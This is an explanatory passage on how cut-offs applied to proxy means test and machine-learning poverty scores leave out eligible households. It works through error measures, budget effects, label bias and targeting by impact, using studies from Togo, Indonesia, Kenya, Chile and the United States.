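# How cut-offs on machine-learning scores miss people entitled to means-tested benefits

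## What a score-based means test is and how its errors are counted

A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or wealth is below a set level. Cash transfers, food vouchers, health fee waivers and housing support are often means-tested. In most wealthy countries, officials can check applicants' recent income data. Many other governments have no such data, so they use a statistical model to estimate each household's living standard from facts about the household. The estimate is a single number, called a score, and only households on one side of a cut-off get the benefit. Because the score is only an estimate, some households that are poor enough to qualify are denied the benefit, and some that are not poor enough receive it.

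Income is hard to observe because, for example, a street trader has no payslip, and a family that eats what it grows has income that never passes through a market. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, also report that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. They worked with the government of Togo on an emergency cash programme called Novissi. Togo's last census dated from 2011 and had no information on wealth or poverty. Newer surveys of living standards had reached only a small fraction of households, so when the pandemic arrived in 2020, the government had no list of who was poor and no time to build one.

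The household-level tests described in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank handbook by Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), differ mainly in how much an official can verify. In an ordinary means test, income or assets determine eligibility, and officials often check them against independent records. In a hybrid means test, officials can verify a good part of a household's income, such as a formal wage, but have to predict the rest, such as farm income. A proxy means test (PMT) predicts all of it from traits that an interviewer can see or easily ask about, such as housing, assets and family size. Chile began using PMTs in the early 1980s. Colombia, Mexico and Costa Rica followed in the 1990s, and the method then spread to many other countries with large informal economies. A World Bank database records how nearly 2,000 programmes select recipients. About 40% of the social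 assistance programmes in it assess individual households, and 31% of those use a PMT. Grosh and colleagues call the method an "imperfect but commonly used alternative".

### From a survey to a payment

A score-based means test starts with a survey of a sample of households. Interviewers ask in detail what each household consumes or earns, and record traits that any household could report quickly. The long interview is too expensive to repeat for a whole population, so the agency needs a model.

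Analysts then train the model on the sample. In a traditional PMT it is usually a linear regression:

estimated living standard = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a trait, such as the number of rooms or whether the roof is metal, and each b is the weight that makes the estimates fit the sample best. The weights are not estimates of causal effects, and a variable is worth keeping in a PMT if it improves prediction. Grosh and colleagues mention a PMT from 2008–09 in which owning camels in one dry region improved the predictions, even though the term was not statistically significant by the usual test.

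Machine-learning versions replace the regression with an algorithm that can use far more inputs and capture more complicated patterns. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues surveyed mobile subscribers to estimate their living standards, then trained an algorithm to predict those estimates from each subscriber's history of phone use. A few programmes have used a formula that was not trained on data. Kenya's cash transfer for orphans and vulnerable children at first asked 17 yes-or-no questions and classed a household as poor if it answered "yes" to eight or more. Evaluations found that this rule was not good at identifying poor households, and the programme moved to a PMT.

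Once the model is trained, the agency can score everyone. For a PMT, it needs the same traits for every household. It gets these from an office interview, a home visit or a social registry, which is a database of households shared by several programmes. For phone-based targeting, it needs every subscriber's phone records, which the operators already hold.

The agency then ranks households by score. Indonesia divides its ranking into ten equal groups, or deciles, and some Indonesians have become reluctant to take part in data collection because they fear being placed in a high decile. An August 2026 opinion article in The Jakarta Post tried to reassure them that a decile is a relative position, not a monthly income figure, so a household in decile 6 is not necessarily rich.

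Agencies commonly set the cut-off in one of two ways. With a fixed threshold, every household whose estimate falls below a given line qualifies, however many there are. With a quota, the agency works up from the household with the lowest estimate until the places run out, and the estimate of the last household served becomes the cut-off. The rural expansion of Novissi had money for 29% of people in the areas it covered, so its budget determined the cut-off.

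Payment is the last step and has its own requirements. Novissi paid through mobile money, so a person without access to a phone could not receive the benefit, however poor they were.

### What benefit offices use scores for

The simplest use of a score is to decide eligibility. Colombia scores households with a proxy means test (PMT) called SISBEN, and several programmes can apply their own cut-offs to a single score of this kind. If the cut-off is a fixed threshold, a household's result depends only on its own score.

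When rationed help is allocated by ranking people, whether someone qualifies also depends on everyone else. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule formally. Let α be the share of people the programme can serve, and let f(x) be the model's estimate of the probability that a person with known traits x is among the worst-off. The programme serves everyone whose f(x) is at least t, and the planner sets t so that no more than the share α qualifies. The paper's two case studies are cash transfers in Ethiopia and employment services in Germany, where the worst-off are jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. A family whose circumstances haven't changed can lose its place because the budget shrank or families with higher estimates registered.

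Benefit offices also use scores to choose which claims to check. Here the score estimates the risk that a claim is wrong, through fraud or honest error, and staff review the claims with the highest scores. The people concerned have already applied, and many already receive the money. Because the office is looking for incorrect claims rather than poor households, a missed case is an incorrect claim that goes unnoticed, whereas a case missed by a poverty score is a poor household that goes without help. Claimants are harmed by false alarms, when someone entitled to the full amount may face demands for documents or a stopped payment.

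### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor, and a programme with 200 places. The agency scores all 1,000 and gives the places to the 200 that look poorest. A score whose estimates explain half of the variation in true living standards would produce roughly these counts:

| | Gets a place | Gets no place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 114 | 86 | 200 |
| Not poor | 86 | 714 | 800 |
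| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The usual error measures are all fractions of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of poor households that get a place | 114 ÷ 200 | 57% |
| Exclusion error | Share of poor households that get no place | 86 ÷ 200 | 43% |
| Precision | Share of places that go to poor households | 114 ÷ 200 | 57% |
| Inclusion error | Share of places that go to households that are not poor | 86 ÷ 200 | 43% |
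| Accuracy | Share of all households on the correct side of the cut-off | (114 + 714) ÷ 1,000 | 83% |

Recall and precision are equal only because there are as many places as poor households, 200 of each, so each poor household missed leaves a place for one that is not poor. Even if the score were perfect, recall could not exceed 50% with 100 places, and precision could not exceed 50% with 400.

Accuracy is the figure most likely to mislead, because it is a bad measure of how well a score finds poor people when most people are outside the target group. In this invented example it is 83%, but a rule that helped nobody would score 80%, because it would be right about all 800 households that are not poor. A lottery for the 200 places would reach 40 of the 200 poor households on average and still score 68%. The same problem occurs in the rural Novissi evaluation, where the target group was the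 poorest 29%, so refusing everyone would have been correct 71% of the time. Aiken and colleagues report an accuracy of 69% for their phone-based score, even though it was clearly better than chance at finding poor people.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. The 86 households that are not poor but get a place make up 43% of recipients, but only 11% of all households that are not poor. An evaluation that reports the 11% figure, or its complement, specificity (89% here), can make the programme look much better targeted.

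Another common measure, AUC, ignores the cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen poor household as needier than a randomly chosen household that is not poor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The 114 poor households with a place all rank ahead of the 714 other households without one, which puts 81,396 pairs in the right order. The 86 poor households that missed out all rank behind the 86 that displaced them, which puts 7,396 pairs in the wrong order. The order of the remaining pairs can't be worked out from the table, so an AUC anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.95 is compatible with the same 86 missed households. AUC is useful for comparing models before anyone has fixed a budget, but an agency cannot use it to work out how many poor households a particular cut-off will leave out.

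None of these measures reflects how poor the missed households are. Exclusion error is 43% whether the 86 missed households are just under the poverty line or have almost nothing. Grosh and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They recommend looking at results across the whole distribution, so that in a programme meant for the poorest 20%, missing a household at the 5th percentile counts more than missing one at the 19th.

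### One name for two different counts

In a published study, "exclusion error" may cover only the people in the target group whom the score wrongly excluded, or everyone in that group whom the programme failed to reach. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the formula can be the same for both.

To test a score alone, researchers train a model on some households, predict the living standards of others whose true figures they already have, and count the poor households that the model places above the cut-off. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025) did this with Indonesian survey data in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, treating the poorest 40% as the target group. Their exclusion error fell from 28% to 20% when the models took account of neighbouring districts. These figures cover only errors in the score, because no household had to apply, prove an identity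 or collect a payment.

A study of the programme looks at who actually receives the benefit, so it counts a poor household as missed if it gets nothing, whatever the reason. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) used national household surveys and found exclusion errors between 44% and 97% in programmes for the poorest quarter or less of their intended category. *Targeting Mechanisms and Exclusion Errors in Cash Transfer Programs* (American Institutes for Research, 2026) also defines exclusion error as the share of eligible households that do not receive benefits, and it sorts the causes in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. It classes statistical models and the choice of areas as design causes, and data-entry errors, late updates, complicated enrolment and heavy reliance on online registration as implementation causes. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017) makes a similar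 distinction for proxy means tests, between errors built into the method and errors that implementation adds, and considers both large.

The running example shows how much the two counts can differ. Suppose that 24 of the 114 poor households with a qualifying score never get paid, because a document does not match or a message goes to an old phone number, and that no other households take their places. The programme then reaches 90 poor households, and its exclusion error is 55%. The score accounts for 43 percentage points of that error, and the later steps account for the other 12, which a better model would not reduce.

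A small budget can also produce a high exclusion error even if no one makes a mistake. Grosh and colleagues point out that if a programme has places for 20% of the population and 40% are poor, it will miss at least half of the poor. Kidd and Athias acknowledge that when they measured exclusion among the poorest fifth, some of it in small programmes came from low coverage as well as from poor targeting.

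The choice of target group can change the exclusion error almost as much. Brazil's Bolsa Escola paid families with children aged 7 to 14 and an income below a programme-specific limit. Measured against all households under the poverty line in a 2004 survey, its exclusion error was 74%. When Grosh and colleagues counted only households that met the programme's rules, the error fell to 51%. Many of the households first counted as excluded had no child in the eligible age range, so they could not have qualified.

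Timing also distorts the error counts, because a survey rarely takes place on the day an office assesses a claim. A family that lost its income a few days before the interview and has not yet applied appears in the data as poor and excluded. Another family may have qualified two years earlier for 36 months of payments, invested some of the money in poultry and risen above the line by the time of the interview. It appears as an inclusion error, although the programme is paying it as the rules require.

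## How a cut-off turns an imperfect score into missed households

When a programme has 200 places for 200 poor households and selects them using a score that explains half of the variation in living standards, it reaches 114 of them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) derives the formula behind this count for programmes that rank people by predicted welfare and serve those with the lowest predictions. The same formula gives the result for other scores, budgets and poverty rates.

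### The recall formula

Suppose that true welfare, such as income or consumption, follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose too that the errors in the predictions are normal, with the same spread for high and low predictions. Then:

recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) ÷ β

- α is the share of all households that the programme selects, here 0.2.
- β is the share of all households that are poor, also 0.2 here.
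- Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, because 20% of the curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below the average.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between predicted and true welfare. Its square is R², so an R² of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71.
- Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal quantities with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively. Here it is the share of all households that are both selected and poor.

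At an R² of 0.5, Φ₂ is 0.114, so 11.4% of all households are both selected and poor. Dividing Φ₂ by β gives recall, the share of poor households that get a place, which is 57%. Dividing by α instead would give precision, the share of selected households that are poor. At an R² of 0.25, Φ₂ is 0.087 and recall is 44%.

With 200 places and 200 poor households, the formula gives these results for other values of R²:

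| R² | Recall | Poor households with a place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 20% | 40 |
| 0.15 | 37% | 75 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 114 |
| 0.75 | 71% | 142 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 164 |
| 1 | 100% | 200 |

Even a score with an R² of 0.9 would miss 36 of the 200 poor households, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues put most current systems at around 0.2. Recall is lower than a high R² suggests because R² is in squared units. The standard deviation of the errors is √0.1, or 0.32 times that of true welfare, at an R² of 0.9, and √0.5, or 0.71 times, at an R² of 0.5. The 10th and 30th percentiles of true welfare are only 0.76 standard deviations apart, so a typical error at an R² of 0.5 is almost enough to make a household at the 10th percentile look like one at the 30th.

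Incomes are not normally distributed, because a few people earn many times the average, but the logarithms of income are often close to normally distributed. Taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's rank, so the formula still applies if R² measures how well the model predicts the logarithm of income, which is what analysts generally train a PMT to predict.

Results from real surveys are close to the formula's. *Targeting the Poorest*, a study published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), assessed PMT regressions in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. It found exclusion and inclusion errors of 44% to 55% when a programme covered 20% of the population. For an R² between 0.25 and 0.5, the formula gives 43% to 56%. At 10% coverage, the study found errors of 57% to 71%, and the formula gives 53% to 68%. Error rates are higher in the smaller programme because prediction errors of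 the same size matter more when the target group is a narrower band at the bottom.

The formula is less accurate on the German data that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used as their case study. They trained a model on administrative records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay unemployed, and it reached an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Selecting the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells caught 28% of these long spells, and selecting 25% caught 56%. The formula predicts 23% and 47%. Unemployment spells are far from normally distributed, and the researchers capped them at 24 months, which may explain the gap. An agency can use the formula for a rough forecast, but it should also count the errors in its own data.

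### Changing the number of places

Suppose R² stays at 0.5 and 200 of the 1,000 households are poor. Only the selection rule changes. The counts below are rounded.

| Selection rule | Selected | Poor and selected | Poor and missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 places | 100 | 70 | 130 | 35% | 70% |
| 200 places | 200 | 114 | 86 | 57% | 57% |
| 400 places | 400 | 166 | 34 | 83% | 41% |
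| Predicted welfare below the poverty line | 117 | 78 | 122 | 39% | 67% |

With 100 places, most of the poor households that miss out do so because the quota is too small. When α is no larger than β, recall cannot exceed α ÷ β, which is 50% here. With a better model, the agency could therefore give places to at most 30 of the 130 poor households that miss out. Precision is higher than with 200 places because the agency takes only the households that look poorest.

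Doubling the places from 200 to 400 has the opposite effect. Recall rises from 57% to 83%, and precision falls from 57% to 41%. The extra 200 places go to 52 poor households and 148 that are not poor, so the agency fills nearly four places for each additional poor household it reaches. The pattern is similar in the German data. To catch at least 75% of the people at highest risk, the employment service would have to select a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the high-risk group's share. If the high-risk group is 15% of jobseekers, the service would have to select about 40%.

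Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure success by recall alone, because they study settings in which selecting someone outside the target group does no harm. That is reasonable when selection leads to an interview with a caseworker. In a cash programme, each person selected from outside the target group takes up a payment, and if the budget does not grow with the number of places, everyone gets less. Grosh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical economy of ten people, four of whom have less than the $20 they need. A budget of $30 could pay $15 each to two people who have $8 and $11, lifting both above the $20 line. Spread over all ten people, the same budget would pay $3 each and lift nobody above it. The choice between adding places and improving the model depends on the cost of each.

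### Why a fixed poverty line selects too few households

An agency without a quota can apply the official poverty line to predicted welfare. At an R² of 0.5, it would select 117 households, even though 200 are actually below the line.

The shortfall arises because predictions vary less than true welfare does. A model gives the same estimate to all households with the same recorded traits, and the best such estimate is their average welfare. Some of these households are much poorer than that average, perhaps because of an unrecorded debt or illness, but the model cannot identify them. Its estimates are therefore closer to the national average than the true figures are, which statisticians call shrinkage. Under the formula's assumptions, the variance of the predictions is R² times the variance of true welfare, so at an R² of 0.5 their standard deviation is 71% of the true one.

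The poverty line is still 0.84 true standard deviations below the average, but the predictions vary less than the true values, so the line is 0.84 ÷ 0.71 = 1.19 of their standard deviations below the average. Only 11.7% of a normal distribution lies that far down, so 117 households are selected. Of these, 78 are poor, which gives a recall of 39% and a precision of 67%. With an R² of 0.25, only 46 households would qualify.

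For example, a household at the 10th percentile has true welfare 1.28 standard deviations below the average. At an R² of 0.5, the average prediction for such households is only 0.64 standard deviations below the average, which is above the poverty line. So a household well inside the poorest fifth will usually look as if it does not qualify. Only households below about the 5th percentile have a better than even chance of selection under this rule.

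An agency can correct the number selected by raising the cut-off on predicted welfare. In the example, a cut-off 0.60 true standard deviations below the average would select the same 200 households as a quota of 200. That would bring recall back to 57%, but 86 poor households would still miss out because raising the cut-off doesn't improve the ranking.

In a country where most people are poor, shrinkage has the opposite effect and places too many households below the line. If 60% of households are below the line, the line is above the average, and a model with an R² of 0.5 places about 64% of households under it. Shrinkage may also be stronger for groups whose welfare the recorded traits predict less well.

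### Which poor households miss out

The 86 poor households that miss out with 200 places are not a random sample of the poor. If a household's true welfare is z standard deviations from the average, its chance of selection is:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(α) − ρz) ÷ √(1 − ρ²))

Here Φ turns a position on the standard normal curve back into a share. At an R² of 0.5, the chances are as follows:

| Household's true position | Chance of a place |
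|---|---|
| 2nd percentile | 81% |
| 5th percentile | 68% |
| 10th percentile | 54% |
| 18th percentile | 39% |
| 22nd percentile | 34% |
| 50th percentile | 12% |

Near the line, selection is close to random. A household at the 18th percentile is poor and one at the 22nd is not, but their chances of selection differ by only five percentage points. The score works better further down, where about 30 of the poorest 100 households miss out, compared with 56 of the next 100. The missed households make up 43% of the poor but only about 30% of the total shortfall, which is the sum of how far each poor household falls below the line on the scale used in the formula.

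Grosh and colleagues show a similar pattern in an unnamed country, where a PMT programme designed to cover 17% of the population reached 65% of the poorest tenth and 39% of the next tenth. With an R² of 0.5 and places for 17%, the formula gives 64% and 38%. The handbook doesn't report the model's R², so the close match may be partly luck, but the programme's errors clearly became more common towards the cut-off.

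This is only somewhat reassuring, because even with 200 places, two or three of the poorest 20 households would get nothing. Error rates also don't show how poor the missed people are. In the ten-person economy, the four poor people have $6, $8, $11 and $15. One programme could pay the two poorest, and another could pay the people with $11 and $15. Measured against the $20 line, both would have an exclusion error of 50% and an inclusion error of 0%. But the people left out of the first programme would be a combined $14 below the line, compared with $26 for those left out of the second.

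Grosh and colleagues favour measures that take this into account. One of them, the distributional characteristic index, gives each dollar paid a weight that is larger for poorer recipients. In the handbook's example, the weight is (20 ÷ income)^ε, and ε (epsilon) sets how strongly the measure favours the poorest. If ε is 1, a dollar counts as 3.3 for the person with $6 and 1.3 for the person with $15. The programme for the two poorest then scores 2.9 and the other 1.6. If ε is 2, the scores are 8.7 and 2.5. No statistical test can determine the right ε, because it expresses a judgement about how much more help for the poorest is worth.

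Real models may also do worse for the poorest households than the formula suggests, because the spread of their errors can vary with living standards. In *A Poor Means Test?* (2016), Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle used data from nine African countries and found that the prevailing PMT methods were particularly weak at reaching the poorest. They also simulated a budget large enough to end poverty if the government knew everyone's true living standard. With that budget, none of the targeting methods they tested cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter.

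### Choosing the measure that picks the model

Analysts usually train and compare models using squared error, which is the squared difference between each prediction and the true value, averaged over all households. This measure gives an error about a rich household as much weight as an equal error about a poor one. A model can therefore lower its squared error by getting better at telling comfortable households from wealthy ones, without finding any more poor households.

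Other measures start from the counts of households on each side of the cut-off. One, called F₂, puts more weight on recall than on precision:

F₂ = 5 × poor selected ÷ (5 × poor selected + 4 × poor missed + non-poor selected)

In the denominator of F₂, a missed poor household counts four times as much as a non-poor household that gets a place. F₁ has the same form but weights the two mistakes equally. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between being poor and being selected, with each coded as yes or no. It is 1 when every household is on the correct side of the cut-off and close to 0 when places are assigned by lottery.

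These measures can disagree even about a single score. In the 1,000-household example with an R² of 0.5, the results are:

| Selection rule | F₂ | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted welfare below the poverty line | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 200 places | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 400 places | 0.69 | 0.44 |

F₂ is highest with 400 places, while the Matthews correlation is highest with 200. The squared error is the same in every row, because the predictions have not changed.

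The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In *Machine Learning and Prediction of Beneficiary Eligibility for Social Protection Programs*, a chapter of the World Bank handbook, Areias and Wai-Poi (2022) describe a test, run with two colleagues, that compared 19 algorithms on 17 household surveys from Sub-Saharan Africa, with 100 random resamples of each survey. On squared error, the 12 best algorithms were statistically indistinguishable. One version of quantile regression did badly on squared error and scored below a plain linear regression on the Matthews correlation, but was among the best on F₂.

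An ordinary regression estimates the average living standard of households with given traits. A quantile regression can estimate a lower point, such as the level that only one in five of those households falls below. Its predictions are then lower, so it places more households under a fixed poverty line. This identifies more of the poor but also includes more people who are not poor, and F₂ gives more weight to the first effect than to the second.

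The extra households probably explain much of the method's success on F₂. When the researchers instead gave places to the 10% of households with the lowest scores, the same quantile regression did worse than the plain linear regression on F₁, F₂ and the Matthews correlation. Under a quota, only the ranking of households matters, so lowering everyone's prediction doesn't help. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two selection rules also produced programmes of different sizes. National poverty rates were between 35% and 62% in every survey except the one from Mauritius, so the poverty line usually gave a much larger target group than the 10% quota.

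Brown and colleagues also found that a method aimed at a low quantile did best in most of their cases. Analysts can also focus a model on the poor by giving poor households more weight in an ordinary regression or by dropping the non-poor from the training data, but Grosh and colleagues report that neither improves the models in practice, because some variables are lost.

For many programmes, the choice of algorithm makes little difference. *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used*, another part of the handbook that the World Bank has posted online, puts most of the performance gaps in the African test below 5%. The main exceptions came when the test combined a fixed poverty line with F₂. In that case, a machine-learning method that builds quantile predictions from many small decision trees beat at least 15 of the 18 alternatives by more than 5%. The same part also describes a study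 by McBride and Nichols, using data from Bolivia, Malawi and Timor-Leste, in which machine learning did better than traditional regression on one measure and worse on another.

Officials therefore need to decide which mistakes matter most before analysts compare models. Some worry mainly about missing poor households, while others fear that a few conspicuous inclusion errors, such as paying the mayor's spouse, will discredit the whole programme. The decision is harder when several programmes share one score. A model trained only to separate poor from non-poor households works for one poverty line, and analysts have to re-estimate it for any other. Indonesia considered a separate model for each programme, but the government and its World Bank advisers rejected the idea as too complicated to explain to the ministries that would use the scores.

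Researchers can also train a model directly on the policy goal. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) do this in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, with household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poor live. They treat reducing poverty through cash transfers as a statistical learning problem, using only the limited information that real programmes have. This removes the mismatch between squared error and the purpose of the payments, but someone still has to define the goal. If the goal is the lowest possible poverty rate, lifting a household from just under the line counts as much as lifting one from far below it, and usually costs less.

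## What the score is trained to predict

Developers have to choose a recorded outcome for a model to predict, such as a household's consumption in a survey. They use that outcome as a proxy for need, which no dataset records directly. A model can therefore predict the outcome well and still miss many of the people a programme is meant to help.

Conditional cash transfers show the problem clearly because they aim both to reduce poverty now and to keep teenagers in education. They pay poor families, usually on condition that their children attend school. Crespo (2019), in *Two Become One*, used Chilean government records to compare Chile's existing proxy means test with a machine-learning model as ways of choosing recipients for a hypothetical transfer of this kind. Crespo trained the model to predict which students would drop out within two years, using 50 variables such as age, grades and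 attendance. The students were in seventh grade or above, and their families had registered for social programmes. Crespo counted the fifth with the lowest income per person as poor. About 11% of the students dropped out.

The dropout model had an AUC of 0.87, in line with good models from the United States. With places for 20% of students, the simulated results were:

| How students are chosen | Poor students reached | Future dropouts reached | Places going to students in neither group |
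|---|---|---|---|
| PMT only | 44% | 26% | 49% |
| Dropout model only | 29% | 70% | 44% |
| PMT for a quarter of places, dropout model for the rest | 34% | 65% | 42% |
| PMT for three quarters of places, dropout model for the rest | 39% | 48% | 44% |

A lottery would have reached 20% of each group, so the proxy means test (PMT) was only slightly better than chance at finding future dropouts. Errors in the PMT were not the main reason, because only 28% of future dropouts were among the poorest fifth of students. Even perfect information about income would have raised the share of future dropouts reached by only two percentage points.

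Combining the two tools wasted the fewest places when Crespo valued both groups equally. When one group counted four times as much as the other, using only the tool designed for that group was the best rule in five of six simulations. Officials therefore have to decide how much each purpose matters before they can say which model is better.

### Household consumption and estimates of it

A PMT usually predicts consumption per person, as measured in a household survey. The survey figure depends on how and when interviewers asked the questions, though analysts tend to treat it as the truth. If the resulting errors are larger for some groups than for others, the model reproduces them. This is called label bias, because a "label" is the outcome recorded in the training data.

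Suppose a couple and a family of eight both consume $2 per person per day. The couple reports this correctly, but the person who answers for the large family forgets some of what the others ate and reports $1.60. If this happens often, a model trained on the answers will score large households as poorer than they are. The family will rank ahead of the couple for benefits, although the two households are equally poor. A test against the same survey would not reveal the mistake, because the survey also records the family as poorer.

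In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024) measured this effect with data from an earlier experiment in Tanzania, which had randomly assigned about 4,000 households to different ways of reporting consumption. Some people reported their household's consumption from memory, and others kept a diary, which usually captures more. The poverty rate was 44% among households that relied on memory and 37% among those that kept diaries. Dietrich and colleagues trained one PMT on each kind of data and tested both on the same households, treating the diary figures as true consumption.

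The two models were almost equally accurate by the usual measure, the share of households put on the correct side of the poverty line. The diary-trained model scored 72% and the memory-trained model 70%. Dietrich and colleagues then simulated sharing a fixed budget equally among the households each model classed as poor. They gave more weight to payments to poorer households, as the distributional characteristic index does. They measured the loss from targeting errors as the gap between the weighted total and the total under perfect targeting.

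The loss was up to 5 percentage points larger with the memory-trained model, and this difference made up nearly 30% of that model's total loss. An agency with only memory-based data would not have known about the difference. The gap between the models was about 8 points for smaller households and less than 3 for larger ones.

Much of the overall loss came from smaller payments rather than from missed households. The memory-trained model classed 53% of the test households as poor, compared with 39% for the diary-trained model, so it missed fewer poor households but divided the budget into smaller payments. A quota would remove that part of the loss by fixing the number of payments, but it would not correct a ranking that puts small households too far up the scale.

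The score also depends on the season in which the survey was done. In Malawi, interviewers spread a survey of 11,280 households over a year, and the poverty rate was 61% in the harvest season and 69% in the lean season, when food is scarce. Dietrich and colleagues trained a model on each season's data and applied both to the same households. The two models classified 16% of smaller households differently, but only 5% of larger ones. More careful interviewing can reduce memory errors, but the choice of season depends on whether the programme is meant to relieve seasonal hunger or long-term poverty.

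Dividing consumption by household size is another choice with large effects. A family of four living on $12 a day has $3 per person, so it counts as poorer than a person living alone on $4. But people who live together share rent, fuel and cooking, so some analysts divide by the square root of household size instead. The family's figure is then $6, and the person living alone counts as poorer. When Dietrich and colleagues used this adjustment, memory errors accounted for 80% of the loss among smaller households.

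Sometimes researchers cannot measure consumption for the people in their training data, so they use estimates from a proxy means test (PMT) as the ground truth. In rural Togo, for example, Aiken and colleagues trained their phone model to predict living standards estimated by a PMT. The reported accuracy of such a model measures how closely it matches the PMT's estimates and leaves out the PMT's own errors.

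The recall formula shows roughly how much this can matter. Suppose a PMT explains half of the variation in true consumption, and a phone-based score explains half of the variation in the PMT. If the phone data contain no information about consumption beyond what the PMT captures, the score's correlation with true consumption is √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5, so it explains only a quarter of the variation in true consumption. With places for 20% of households, the score would have a recall of 57% when tested against the PMT, but would reach only 44% of the households that are truly the poorest fifth.

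The true figure could be higher or lower, because phone records may pick up hardship that a PMT misses. A family with a metal roof and a motorcycle may sharply cut its phone spending after losing its income. If the PMT still rates the family as comfortable, training will make the model less likely to rely on the drop in spending, and a test against the PMT will count a correct low estimate as an error.

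### Expected benefit from the transfer

An agency could reasonably rank households by how much the money would improve their lives rather than by need. The two rankings would be similar if the poorest people always gained the most, but some of the poorest may gain less because they have no land, customers or healthy adult worker to put the money to use.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, tested this in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, roughly three quarters of a household's average annual spending, to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Eligible households in the other villages received nothing, so the researchers could compare similar families with and without the money. They interviewed 4,749 eligible households between 9 and 31 months after payments began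 or would have begun.

The researchers used 16 traits of the kind used in a PMT, such as household size and assets, to predict how poor each household would be without the transfer and how much the transfer would raise its consumption, assets and income. They measured poverty per person and gains per household. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. Some households were in both groups.

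Consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half that gained most, but the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the high-gain half. On these averages, choosing the poorest half does more good only if an extra dollar of consumption is worth at least 1.64 times as much to them. The researchers also made this calculation household by household, under a range of standard assumptions about how much more a dollar is worth to poorer people. In every case, the best set of recipients included at least as many high-gain households as very poor ones. The journal version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that choosing only the most deprived is unattractive in this setting "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive".

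Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains from the transfer. Larger households had more working-age adults, gained more and were better off per person without the transfer. Households headed by middle-aged people were more likely to be in the high-gain half, and those headed by young or old people were more likely to be in the poorest half. A programme that ranks households by expected gain could therefore pass over a poor elderly couple in favour of a better-off family that can start a business.

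The result may not apply to ordinary benefits, because a payment of $1,000 is enough to invest in livestock or a shop, while most social assistance arrives in small, regular amounts. Food security was a partial exception. The poorest households gained more on an index based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, although total food consumption followed the main pattern. Haushofer and colleagues think this is because the index reflects food per person, and the same sum buys less per person in a large family. If a programme aims to stop people from going hungry, the index may be closer to that aim than total household spending.

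*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of other programmes, including grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States and smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people with worse expected outcomes gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people with similar expected outcomes.

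Expected benefit is also much harder to predict than poverty. A survey can record how poor a household is, but nobody can observe the same household with and without a transfer, so there is no individual record of the benefit to train a model on. Sharma and Wilder found that ranking by benefit did much better than ranking by risk when they gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, which no real agency could do. In most of the trials, the recorded traits were not enough to predict who would gain. In Kenya, households selected using a plain linear regression gained much less than predicted. An agency that wants to rank people by expected benefit therefore needs a large trial of its own programme, and even that may not be enough.

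### Scores that ration housing for homeless people

Many agencies train the score to predict an outcome already in government records, such as hospital visits or jail bookings, so that they don't need surveys or trials. Some of the clearest evidence on this choice comes from local homelessness services in the United States, which federal rules require to use an assessment tool to decide who has priority for housing support. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, about 800 places became available in 2019 for more than 2,000 eligible households.

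Until 2020, the county used the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), the most common tool of its kind in the country. A worker asked about topics such as drug use, risky behaviour and mental health, and the answers produced a score. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the interview took about 45 minutes and that former clients worried it could retraumatise people. The score also depended on what people were willing to tell a stranger. A county analysis in 2018 found that the score did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. By December 2020, the organisation that maintained the tool had announced plans to phase it out.

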